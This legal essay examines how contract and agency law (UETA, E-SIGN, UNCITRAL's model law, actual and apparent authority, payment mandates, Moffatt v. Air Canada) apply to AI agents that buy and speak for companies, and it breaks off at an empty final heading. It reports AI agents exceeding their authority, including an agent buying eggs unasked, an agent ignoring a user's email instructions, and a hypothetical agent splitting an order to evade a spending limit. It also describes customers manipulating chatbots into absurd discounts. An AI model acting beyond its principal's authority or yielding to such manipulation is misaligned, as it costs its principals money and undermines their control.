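The commissioners wrote UETA for programs that act within preset limits, but in their comment on the definition of an electronic agent, they acknowledged that programs might gain "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically" within the useful life of the Act. They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison about computers that could learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If that happened, the commissioners wrote, courts could construe the definition "accordingly".

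The Act's drafters probably meant courts to include the newer programs. The definition requires only that a program act without human review, and it would be odd for an Act meant to accommodate new technology to exclude the most capable software. But a court that included these programs could no longer give part of the original reason for the rule, that the program simply carried out its user's programming. It would have to point to other reasons, such as the user's decision to deploy the program and the supplier's need to rely on its orders.

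In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, written for a Stanford law and technology center, Diana Stern and Dazza Greenwood describe it as "well-settled" that AI agents can form contracts for their users under UETA. They add that the company that provides and runs the software may be the customer's legal agent. If so, the hotel might have a claim against its vendor, but that would not by itself make the mill's contract any less valid.

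### E-SIGN and its condition

Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000, with nearly the same definition of an electronic agent as UETA's. Baker McKenzie notes that under the Act, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Suppose the hotel refuses to pay for an order and argues that the software's act was not its own. The mill replies that E-SIGN protects contracts made by software, but the statute does so only when the act is attributable to the hotel, which is the point in dispute. E-SIGN provides no test of attribution, so the judge has to find one in UETA, agency law or the general law of contract.

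The condition still has a purpose, because without it a fraudster whose program ordered towels in the hotel's name could try to use E-SIGN against the hotel. With the condition, E-SIGN removes only the objection that no human took part. A party can still object that the order came from somebody else's program, or that the contract is invalid for a reason unrelated to software.

### The UNCITRAL model law

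The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has produced a more complete set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended the text to member states that December. A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that a new text was needed because UNCITRAL's earlier instruments did not adequately address AI's autonomy.

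The model law covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review. This includes systems that may give different outputs for the same input, so an AI agent's unpredictability does not exclude its contracts from the model law. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that it avoided the word "autonomous" because the word might imply that software has a will of its own.

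Article 5 resembles E-SIGN, since it prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed the actions that formed it. But it has no condition about attribution, which the model law handles separately in article 7. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, perhaps by accepting a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise an action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide says this means the person with the strongest link to the action, and it lists several factors that may help to identify that person:

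- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the parties' own practices.

The user doesn't have to know what the system did. A court also cannot refuse attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

This is clearer than UETA in one respect. The UETA comment refers to the person "operating or programing the machine", which leaves it unclear who is meant when, as with the hotel's AI agent, the operator and the programmer are different companies. Under article 7 the buyer is almost certainly the hotel, which deployed the agent, set its spending limit and receives the linen. The model law doesn't affect any claim the hotel may have against the vendor for selling it faulty software.

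Under Article 8, which legislatures can leave out, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Gilbert + Tobin describes a man who got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to sell him a new car for $1. Article 8 would give the dealer a good defense, because no car dealer expects to make such a sale and the buyer surely knew that.

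Gilbert + Tobin objects that reasonableness is an uncertain standard for AI, because people who use AI should expect it to act unexpectedly. Taken literally, this objection would make article 8 useless, because any user could have foreseen some surprising action. A court would do better to ask whether the user could have expected the kind of action the agent took. The dealer might have expected its chatbot to misstate a car's fuel economy without expecting it to give the car away. UETA has no comparable rule, so an American dealer would have to rely on the common law, including the law of mistake.

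UNCITRAL made article 8 optional partly because a special rule might interfere with countries' existing contract law. It also considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when software acts, but left the question to judges. One suggestion had been to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, much as the UETA comment does.

UNCITRAL's records do not yet show that any country has enacted the model law. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of September 1, 2026, has no column for it. A separate list from UNCITRAL (2026) records six enactments of its model laws in 2025, by five countries, all of older texts. More than 90 states have enacted the 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Commonwealth countries may adopt the new law indirectly. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template statute that would help them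 adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including this one.

ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an observer's report on the commission's summer session, says that UNCITRAL's secretariat will work with the European Law Institute and other organizations on model contract terms for automated contracting. Businesses may not have to wait for legislation, because they could put such terms into their own agreements, including a procedure for deciding which party an automated order is attributed to.

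### An order at 3 a.m.

Suppose the hotel's AI agent finds at 3 a.m. that towels are running low. It orders 400 towels at $10 each, for a total of $4,000, through the mill's online system. The mill's software confirms the order within seconds, and nobody at either company sees it. The table shows how UETA applies to this order.

| Question | UETA section | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply? | 3 and 5 | Yes. It covers sales of goods, and the companies' use of an online ordering account shows that they agreed to deal electronically. |
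| Are the two programs electronic agents? | 2 | Yes. Each acts without human review. |
| Did the mill receive the order? | 15 | Yes, once the order reached the system the mill uses for orders in a form it could process. Nobody had to read it. |
| Is there a signed writing? | 7 | Yes, if the electronic order includes the hotel's name as a signature. Sales of goods for $500 or more generally require a signed writing. |
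| Whose order is it? | 9 | The hotel's, if the software is the hotel's tool. |
| Can the exchange form a contract? | 14 | Yes, although no individual knew about it. |
| Does an error change the result? | 10 | No. The order arrived as the software sent it. |

Under UETA, an order placed by software can carry the owner's signature, even though the act defines an electronic signature as something a person adopts with the intent to sign and no person acts when the order is placed. When the commissioners discussed a computer that orders goods automatically, they treated both the order and the owner's name on it as attributable to the owner. The intent to sign, like the intent to buy, comes from setting up and using the system.

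The hotel should expect to pay for the linen. Its best argument would be that the order can't be attributed to it because the AI agent chose the quantity and the supplier, whereas the commissioners' example fits a script that reorders 200 towels whenever stock falls below 100. But the hotel gave the agent the task, the account and the $5,000 limit, and this order is for ordinary linen within that limit. A court would have little reason to treat it differently from the scripted order.

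Once the order is attributable to the hotel, E-SIGN's condition is met, and the hotel cannot object merely because software placed the order. The UNCITRAL model law would lead to the same result. Article 7 would attribute the order to the hotel as the system's user, and article 8 would not help the hotel, because it installed the software to buy towels.

### What the statutes leave to the common law

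Section 14 of UETA provides only that programs can form a contract. Whether they did so in a particular case depends on ordinary contract law. If the mill's software had confirmed 400 towels at $12 each, a court would have to decide whether that reply was an acceptance or a new offer. An automatic acknowledgment proves that the mill received a message, but not that the message matched what the hotel's software sent. Ordinary law also determines the terms, including any that the programs' messages did not cover, such as who pays if the towels are damaged on the way.

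The statutes also have no rules on the limits of an electronic agent's authority. They don't specify whether the hotel must honor an order above its $5,000 limit, or whether the mill's knowledge of the limit would matter. A court has to find those rules in agency or contract law.

The law of mistake governs many of the remaining problems. Suppose the AI agent misreads a stock count and spends $4,000 on towels the hotel already has. Under UETA, the order would still be the hotel's, and section 10 would not let the hotel cancel it, because the error occurred before the order was sent. The hotel would have to persuade a court that the common law excuses a mistake made by its software.

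## What an AI agent is authorized to do

The electronic transactions statutes don't limit what the hotel's linen software may buy. In agency law, the first limit on what an agent may do is the agent's actual authority. The rules on actual authority are the most detailed available on how far a delegated task extends, and a court would have them to work with if it applied them to software by analogy.

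### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she "reasonably believes" from what the principal has communicated to her that the principal wishes her to act that way. She must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable. A purchasing manager who knows the hotel is about to close has no authority to order a year's supply of sheets, even if nobody has canceled her standing instructions. A manager who sincerely but unreasonably thinks she may redecorate the lobby also lacks authority to do it.

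Express authority covers what the principal directly told the agent to do. Implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", in the words of section 2.02, as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. Open Casebook gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes. He can presumably order the parts he needs, but he can't open a research laboratory to develop new braking technology at the owner's expense.

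When an agent does something its instructions don't mention, courts ask how closely that act is related to the task. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) discusses *Dye v. Tamko*, in which roofers ordered and opened shingles whose packaging displayed contract terms. The court held the homeowners to those terms because the roofers' authority to buy shingles included authority to accept the terms of sale. Open Casebook describes *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so. An AI agent that buys linen for a hotel will accept many sellers' terms. Its authority to buy probably lets it accept a clause on late payment, but probably not one that gives up the hotel's unrelated claims against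 the seller.

An agent with broad instructions has to use judgment, and the principal takes the risk that she will use it differently than he would have. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that the agent must interpret instructions as she reasonably thinks the principal would want at the time she acts. If she does, his advance consent binds him to the deal she makes, even if he no longer wants it by then.

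### What "reasonably understood" can mean for a model

All of this depends on what the agent understood, and it is unclear what that means for a language model. A court can ask a purchasing manager what she thought the hotel wanted. A model will also give reasons for an order if asked, but Desai and Riedl caution that these may not match how the software arrived at its action. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, adds that when software infers its authority from ranking rules or statistical models, it is hard to judge whether the inference was reasonable, or to trace it to anything the principal communicated.

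A court would therefore need a substitute for the agent's understanding. Suppose the hotel instructs its AI agent to keep the linen closet full. The inbox the agent monitors contains an email about a renovation that will close half the rooms next month. The agent orders the usual 400 towels anyway.

The court could look only at the instruction's objective meaning, in which case the order is authorized because it keeps the closet full. This approach is easy to apply and requires no theory of what models understand. But under the Restatement, an instruction's meaning depends on its context, including circumstances of which the agent has notice, and any meaning the agent knows the principal intended takes priority over a reasonable reader's interpretation. A court that ignored the email would give the AI agent authority that a human agent with the same information would not have.

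The court could instead ask what a human agent in the same position would have understood. A manager who had read the email would have ordered fewer towels or asked first, so the order is probably unauthorized. This test is the closest substitute for the existing rule, which already refers to "a reasonable person in the agent's position". The court would have to decide what the imaginary manager knows. She should not be assumed to know about the renovation if the staff discussed it only in the corridor. A harder case is an AI agent with access to 10,000 emails, which no manager could read before placing an order. The court could sensibly count what the software retrieved or had the job of checking, but not everything it could have found.

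A third possible test is what the deployer knew the system would do. If the hotel had learned in testing that the agent always ignores emails, it knew that orders would continue through the renovation and arguably accepted them. This fits the idea behind the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act that a user's intention comes from setting up and using the machine. As a general test, however, it would reward ignorance, since a hotel that never tested its software would know least about its behavior and so have authorized the least. Knowing that something may happen is also different from wanting it. An employer who knows that a clerk occasionally misplaces a decimal point has not authorized the clerk to order ten times too many towels.

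The comparison with a human agent is the best of these substitutes. It allows the deployer's knowledge to serve as evidence of what it wanted, especially if the deployer saw a pattern of orders and did nothing. The comparison drops the requirement of an actual belief, so an order that makes sense on the available facts would count as authorized even if the software reached it in a bizarre way. That seems acceptable, because the hotel would have received the kind of order it asked for.

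The same approach can handle a principal's change of mind. Under the Restatement, a principal who withdraws authority ends it only when the agent has notice. If the head of housekeeping types "no more orders this week" into the AI agent's instructions, its authority to order that week ends, because a human who received that message would stop. The authority continues if she only writes the message in a notebook.

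### Incomplete instructions as a problem in computer science

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the problem of implied authority to under-specification, the difficulty programmers have in telling a program everything that matters about a goal. A later article by Riedl and Desai explains the problem with a chess program. If the program can only move pieces on a board, "win the game" is a complete instruction. If it can also act outside the board, it might distract its opponent or take extra computing power, both of which would serve the stated goal.

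Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who is told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant can send it by FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or the postal service for $75, and picks FedEx. They conclude that the assistant likely had implied authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of other directions. The law fills the gap in the instruction with a standard of reasonableness. Computer scientists try to fill it with value alignment, which means training a model to act consistently with human values when its stated objective is incomplete.

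Agency law and AI alignment share a problem, but their solutions serve different purposes. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but those aims don't determine whether this employer would mind paying $150. Authority depends on one principal's wishes, so whether an AI agent is well aligned doesn't settle whether it acted within its authority. The law also decides who bears the loss after a mistake, whereas training is meant to make the mistake less likely.

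*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI agents stay within the scope of a plain-language instruction when no technical control forces them to. It treats exceeding that scope as a breach of trust even if no harm results. In agency law, section 8.09 of the Restatement likewise requires an agent to act only within her actual authority, even when disobedience would be profitable.

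### Limits built into software

A human agent who exceeds her authority may lose her pay, owe the principal damages or become personally liable on the deal. Those threats have no effect on software. But Desai and Riedl argue that software design can limit an AI agent more firmly than the law limits a person, because a person can break a rule and accept the consequences, while a program can't complete an action that another system blocks.

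Their argument relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An API accepts requests only in a fixed form and can reject them. In one of their examples, a historian called Marla asks an AI agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book whose price has been driven up to $24 million by two sellers' pricing programs, as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. It tries to buy the book, but Marla's card company declines the payment because the price exceeds her credit limit.

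This works for the $24 million book, but Marla's credit limit measures what she can borrow, which is a poor guide to what she wants to spend on a book. If the price had been $4,000 and her limit $10,000, the same systems would have completed the sale. Desai and Riedl report a similar case. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before any significant action, but it bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. They also concede that an AI agent called OpenClaw can get around some of these barriers, because it can run any command its user could type into the computer. A security researcher at Meta had to intervene when OpenClaw ignored her instructions about her email.

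A firm limit can also block a purchase that the principal would want. Suppose a burst pipe ruins every towel in the hotel and replacements cost $6,000. A human manager with a $5,000 limit could phone the owner or, in an emergency, might reasonably conclude that the owner would want the towels. A program with the same fixed limit would not place the order. Hotels may well prefer that, since an occasional shortage of towels does less harm than software that decides for itself when its limit applies. But the software then follows a narrower rule than actual authority, which depends on what the hotel would want.

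Desai and Riedl's argument is therefore strongest for limits that someone can write down in advance, such as a maximum price. They accept that a user can easily see when an AI agent has broken an explicit limit but may not be able to tell when it has exceeded its implied authority. For those cases, they suggest that the agent explain any irreversible step before taking it, so that the user can correct the agent. That would turn some questions of implied authority into questions of express authority, but it would also require human attention, which the software was meant to save.

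### Permission and authority

An AI agent's passwords and payment tokens can let it do things it has no authority to do, just as a housekeeper's master key opens rooms she isn't allowed to enter. If a hotel links its linen-ordering software to a card with a $20,000 credit line and tells it to spend no more than $5,000 per order, the software can place a $15,000 order but has no actual authority to do so.

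People who build AI agents can easily confuse an agent's technical permissions with its authority, because permissions are much more precise than instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "handle my travel", which sets no spending limit, names no acceptable airports and leaves unclear whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The paper recommends translating such instructions into specific limits that a machine can enforce, and warns against assuming that an agent is authorized to do something just because it technically can.

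Even careful permissions leave gaps. FBT Gibbons describes an office manager who tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase complies with the software's substitution rule and spending threshold, but the manager says she never agreed to a new seller or a delivery premium. The log can prove that the agent followed its settings, but she disputes whether those settings matched her request.

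Settings are still useful evidence of authority. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, a user's commands and configuration may show express authority, and repeatedly letting an agent perform a kind of task without intervening may show implied authority. A setting's value as evidence depends largely on who chose it. A limit that the hotel typed in itself is close to a written instruction, but a $10,000 default that the vendor chose and the hotel never looked at is poor evidence of what the hotel wanted.

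### Signed mandates

Payment companies are trying to close the gap by recording the user's instructions in a form that others can verify. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are digital documents signed cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the original design, in which an intent mandate recorded the user's general instruction and a cart mandate recorded approval of a particular purchase. For tasks the user had authorized in advance, the agent could produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase met the user's conditions exactly.

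The current version distinguishes between authorizing the purchase and authorizing the payment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) sets out the steps when the user is present:

1. The AI agent assembles a purchase and sends its details to a "trusted surface", a screen separate from the agent.
2. The user sees the details there and confirms them, and the trusted surface signs a checkout mandate and a payment mandate with the user's signing authority.
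3. The merchant verifies that the signed checkout mandate matches the checkout it offered.
4. The payment processor verifies the payment mandate and issues a signed receipt.

This leaves little room for dispute about authority, since the user has approved the specific purchase.

When the user is absent, as with the hotel's order at 3 a.m., the user signs "open" mandates in advance. *ActWithin* (2026), drawing on AP2's documentation of November 2026, explains that these mandates identify the agent's own cryptographic key and contain constraints, which can include a total budget and a maximum number of purchases. The agent later presents the open mandates along with final mandates it has signed itself.

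An open mandate is strong evidence of express limits. If the hotel signs one for linen at up to $5,000 per order, nobody can credibly claim that it authorized $7,000, and the checks should stop the order anyway. The mandate is weaker evidence of what the hotel authorized within those limits. An order for $4,900 worth of embroidered napkins might satisfy every constraint even though no sensible purchasing manager would have thought the hotel wanted it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that these protocols strongly prove the facts the parties sign but do not show that the cart matched the person's request. The protocols also work only with merchants that have adopted them.

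A mandate can conflict with the hotel's other instructions. The hotel might sign a $10,000 mandate so that its orders aren't rejected, but tell the software to stay under $5,000. The mandate would matter a great deal to a supplier relying on the software's apparent authority. To decide the software's actual authority, a court would have to weigh the mandate against the $5,000 instruction, which was equally genuine.

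### Transfers that a consumer did not intend

For consumers who pay through an AI agent, the payment method may matter more than the limits of the agent's authority. Suppose a traveler tells her AI agent to book a room for under $200, and it books a $900 suite.

If she pays by debit card, the federal Regulation E applies. Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, a reprint of the rule under its older numbering, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The agent had no actual authority to spend $900, but the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom she gave the "access device" for her account, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The official commentary, in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, applies this exclusion to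 someone such as a family member who has permission to make transfers. If that person exceeds the permission, the consumer is fully liable until she notifies the bank. Agency law and Regulation E can therefore classify the same payment differently.

eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits what a consumer owes to $50 if she reports her stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft, but the traveler may owe the full $900.

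The consumer might argue that the exclusion covers only a "person", which software is not. That argument would probably fail. If the software is just her tool, she started the transfer herself, so it was never unauthorized. If the person is the company that runs the software, she gave that company her card details, so the exclusion applies. She has a better argument if the payment was made with one of the newer tokens that only the AI agent can use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access "that may be used by the consumer" to start transfers. A token that she can't use herself arguably falls outside that definition, and whether the agent had actual authority would then matter again. The bank would reply that she uses the token through her agent.

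A different rule, Regulation Z, governs credit cards. It treats a payment as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, concludes that this standard arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept. That might help a buyer who refuses an unwanted parcel, but it would help the reporter less if he kept the eggs.

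The card networks' dispute procedures don't yet fit these cases well. FBT Gibbons notes that a merchant usually answers a disputed charge by proving that the customer logged in, the payment cleared and the goods arrived. A customer can admit all of that and still say her agent exceeded her instructions. According to Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 gave agent platforms new duties but created no separate dispute rules for purchases by agents.

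### A $7,000 order

Regulation E does not protect business accounts, so the hotel would have to argue directly about the agent's authority. Suppose the hotel tells its AI agent: "Keep the linen closet full at the best price. Spend no more than $5,000 on any order." The hotel doesn't build the limit into the ordering account. The mill normally charges $10 per towel but offers 1,000 towels at $7 each. The agent, which usually orders 400, buys 1,000 for $7,000, saving $3,000 off the normal price.

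The mill could reasonably argue that the order was authorized. The instruction was to get the best price, and the agent found one that saves $3,000 on towels the hotel will eventually need. A spending limit is meant to prevent waste, and this order arguably avoids it. If the hotel had also paid three earlier invoices of between $5,200 and $5,800 without comment, the mill would argue that those payments showed the limit was approximate. The agent's log might also help the mill if it shows that the agent compared five suppliers and calculated the saving before ordering.

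The hotel would first argue that "best price" guides the choice among orders of up to $5,000. If the software could exceed the limit whenever it found a bargain, the limit would hardly ever apply, because finding bargains is the software's job. The hotel also has limited room for towels and limited cash to spend on them each month. Past practice helps the mill less if the earlier overruns were shipping charges added after the agent had placed orders within the limit. Even if they weren't, tolerating an extra $800 is weak evidence that the hotel would approve an extra $2,000.

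The log may hurt the mill's case more than it helps. It may show that the $5,000 limit was in the text the model was working from, and a human agent with that text would have known the order was too large and would have asked. The record of what information the model had is also more reliable than the model's stated reasons, which it may have produced after the fact. If the log shows that the discount expired at 4 a.m. and nobody was awake to answer, the mill's case improves slightly, but missing a sale on towels is much less urgent than a burst pipe.

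The hotel should win on actual authority. The result might be different if it had written "try to stay around $5,000", or if the agent had made a $6,800 bulk purchase in the spring and the head of housekeeping had told it to look for more deals like that. The case would also be closer if the agent had split the purchase into two orders of $3,500 on the same night. Each order would comply with the literal instruction, so a court that looked only at objective meaning would probably find authority, even though a human purchasing manager would know that she was evading the limit.

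The hotel could win this argument and still be bound by the contract. The mill never saw the instruction, and may be able to enforce the order if the hotel made the software appear to have more authority than it had.

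## When outsiders may rely on what an AI agent says or does

Agency law protects outsiders such as the mill through apparent authority, which can bind the hotel even to an order it had forbidden.

### Where the belief has to come from

Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, someone has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that they may act for the principal and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct. Actual authority depends instead on the agent's own reasonable belief, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out. Apparent authority is therefore much easier to apply to software, because a court can look at what the principal did and what the third party could reasonably make of it, without having to work out what a language model understood.

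The section covers "an agent or other actor", so even someone who was never the hotel's agent can have apparent authority. A court might still require the actor to be a person, which software is not. It could then treat the order as the hotel's own message and read it as a reasonable supplier would, which would often produce the same result.

An agent cannot create authority by claiming to have it. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency*, a guide to the common law in Singapore, explains that otherwise anyone with some connection to a company could bind it, and companies would have to warn the world about what each employee may not do. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, likewise states that apparent agency can never arise "solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If the linen software tells a new supplier that it is authorized to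 spend up to $20,000, that statement alone doesn't bind the hotel.

The hotel can make the necessary manifestation without mentioning authority, for example by giving someone a job that normally carries it. But some job titles imply little authority. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the title "finance director" did not give a brewery's finance director apparent authority to borrow from several banks.

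### Chatbots on websites and software with accounts

A company that puts a chatbot on its website probably manifests that the chatbot has authority to answer the questions customers normally ask there. If a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that her room rate includes breakfast, she has no reason to doubt it, but she would have good reason to doubt its offer of a ten-year lease on the ballroom. The title "virtual assistant" is at least as vague as "finance director" and doesn't suggest a power to negotiate.

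*Kelly v Fraser*, which Singapore Law Watch describes, offers a narrower basis for relying on a chatbot. The head of a company's benefits division told an employee that the staff pension plan had accepted a transfer from his previous employer's plan. The trustees had not approved the transfer, and the head had no power to do so. The court still held the trustees to this statement because they had given the head the job of communicating their approvals. A chatbot given the job of telling customers a company's refund policy has a similar role, even if it has no power to set the policy. Courts apply this exception cautiously because it comes close to letting agents vouch for their own authority.

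An ordering account is stronger evidence of authority than a chat window. When the hotel opens an account with the mill and connects its software to it, the hotel itself makes the software's orders look like its own. If the hotel later withdraws the software's actual authority to buy but leaves the account open and doesn't tell the mill, the mill may keep relying on the account for as long as that is reasonable, under section 3.11 of the Restatement.

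*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving third parties verifiable proof of when and under what conditions an AI agent may act, which would reduce the need for apparent authority. Such proof would prevent many disputes, but it can mislead. Suppose a mill sees the hotel's payment mandate for $10,000 but not its private instruction to stay under $5,000. The mill should be able to enforce an ordinary linen order for $8,000.

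### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the Canadian small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake without using apparent authority.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and later a return ticket for C$845.38, then applied for a partial refund on November 17. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed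 to the link.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts often quote them as the airline's. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

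The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, a tort. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that the airline owed a duty to its customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It could not explain why its bereavement page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. (He seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt C$10.)

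If the case had been about apparent authority, the tribunal would have asked whether the chatbot's offer bound the airline, and the airline's care would have been irrelevant. In negligence, a company that took reasonable care has a defense. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the page that contradicted it. A company relying on this defense will probably need to produce its testing records.

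The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has limited weight as a precedent. In an exchange among law academics, Steve Hedley described it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked whether the airline's missing contract terms would have held up against a consumer. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

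### Google's search summaries

A German court went further in May 2026 and treated the words of Google's AI system as Google's own. A Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries had sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting summary began with "Yes", described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do. Its first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

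The court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable. The AI summary organized the material in its own way and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement isn't normally excused because others can disprove it. It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without reading the article inside. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

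This was an injunction in tort, for which the publisher did not have to prove fault. Apparent authority would not have helped the publisher, because it had never relied on the summary. The reasoning also fits Google better than the hotel, which can write instructions for a vendor's chatbot but has little influence over the model's algorithms.

The ruling may not last, since the trade magazine Security Management reports that Google has announced an appeal. It may also be narrower than it looks, because the court did not decide whether a duty to check a summary arises only after a complaint. The court left that question open because the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form. Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about summaries that recommended cheaper versions of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer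 Privileged* (2026) reconciles the two decisions by noting that the Berlin summaries stayed close to the search results, while the Munich summary added new claims.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, connects the Munich ruling with *Moffatt* and concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Neither decision did so. Companies might prefer this treatment because they could argue that the agent had no authority to make a promise and that the customer should have known, which they can't argue about their own statements.

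English law is less settled. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* summarizes a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce found no English legal authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company, but thought a company might be liable if it held out a chatbot as communicating for it. The statement, published in July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*), is guidance, so a court could disagree.

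### Manipulated chatbots and disclaimers

The requirement that the belief be reasonable protects companies from customers who talk a chatbot into an absurd promise. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour getting its chatbot to offer ever larger discounts. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The business canceled the order and refunded the deposit.

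The customer would have a weak claim to apparent authority. Shops give discount codes through chat, so a customer who asked once and received 10% off could reasonably believe the shop approved it. But few shops sell at 80% off on request, and the ordering system's rejection was a further warning. The hour of persuasion hurts the claim less than it might seem to, because customers may haggle with human salespeople too. If the customer had told the chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions, the claim would be much weaker, because nobody can reasonably believe that a company approves of a promise obtained that way.

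The man who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 has an even weaker claim. Gilbert + Tobin recounts that the chatbot called the deal "legally binding". But that was only the chatbot's statement about its own power, and nothing the dealer had done suggested that it would sell a car for $1.

Hinojosa argues that disclaimers should not protect businesses, because customers reasonably rely on an official service channel and companies could otherwise use cheap automation to avoid liability. That seems too broad for apparent authority, which depends on what the company leads customers to believe. If a notice beside the chat window says that the assistant cannot agree to discounts, a customer who reads it can't reasonably believe that it can. A warning that the assistant "may make mistakes" is much less useful to the company, because it doesn't tell customers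 which answers to doubt and is hard to reconcile with inviting them to ask the assistant about refunds. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, another summary of the UK taskforce's statement, advises companies to tell users that a chatbot is AI, that it may be wrong and that its views are not the company's. That may help against a claim over a false statement, but a hotel that takes bookings by chatbot can hardly tell guests that none of the chatbot's answers bind the hotel.

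Consumer law may apply regardless of the notice's wording. According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Businesses should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

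### Sellers who do not know that software is buying

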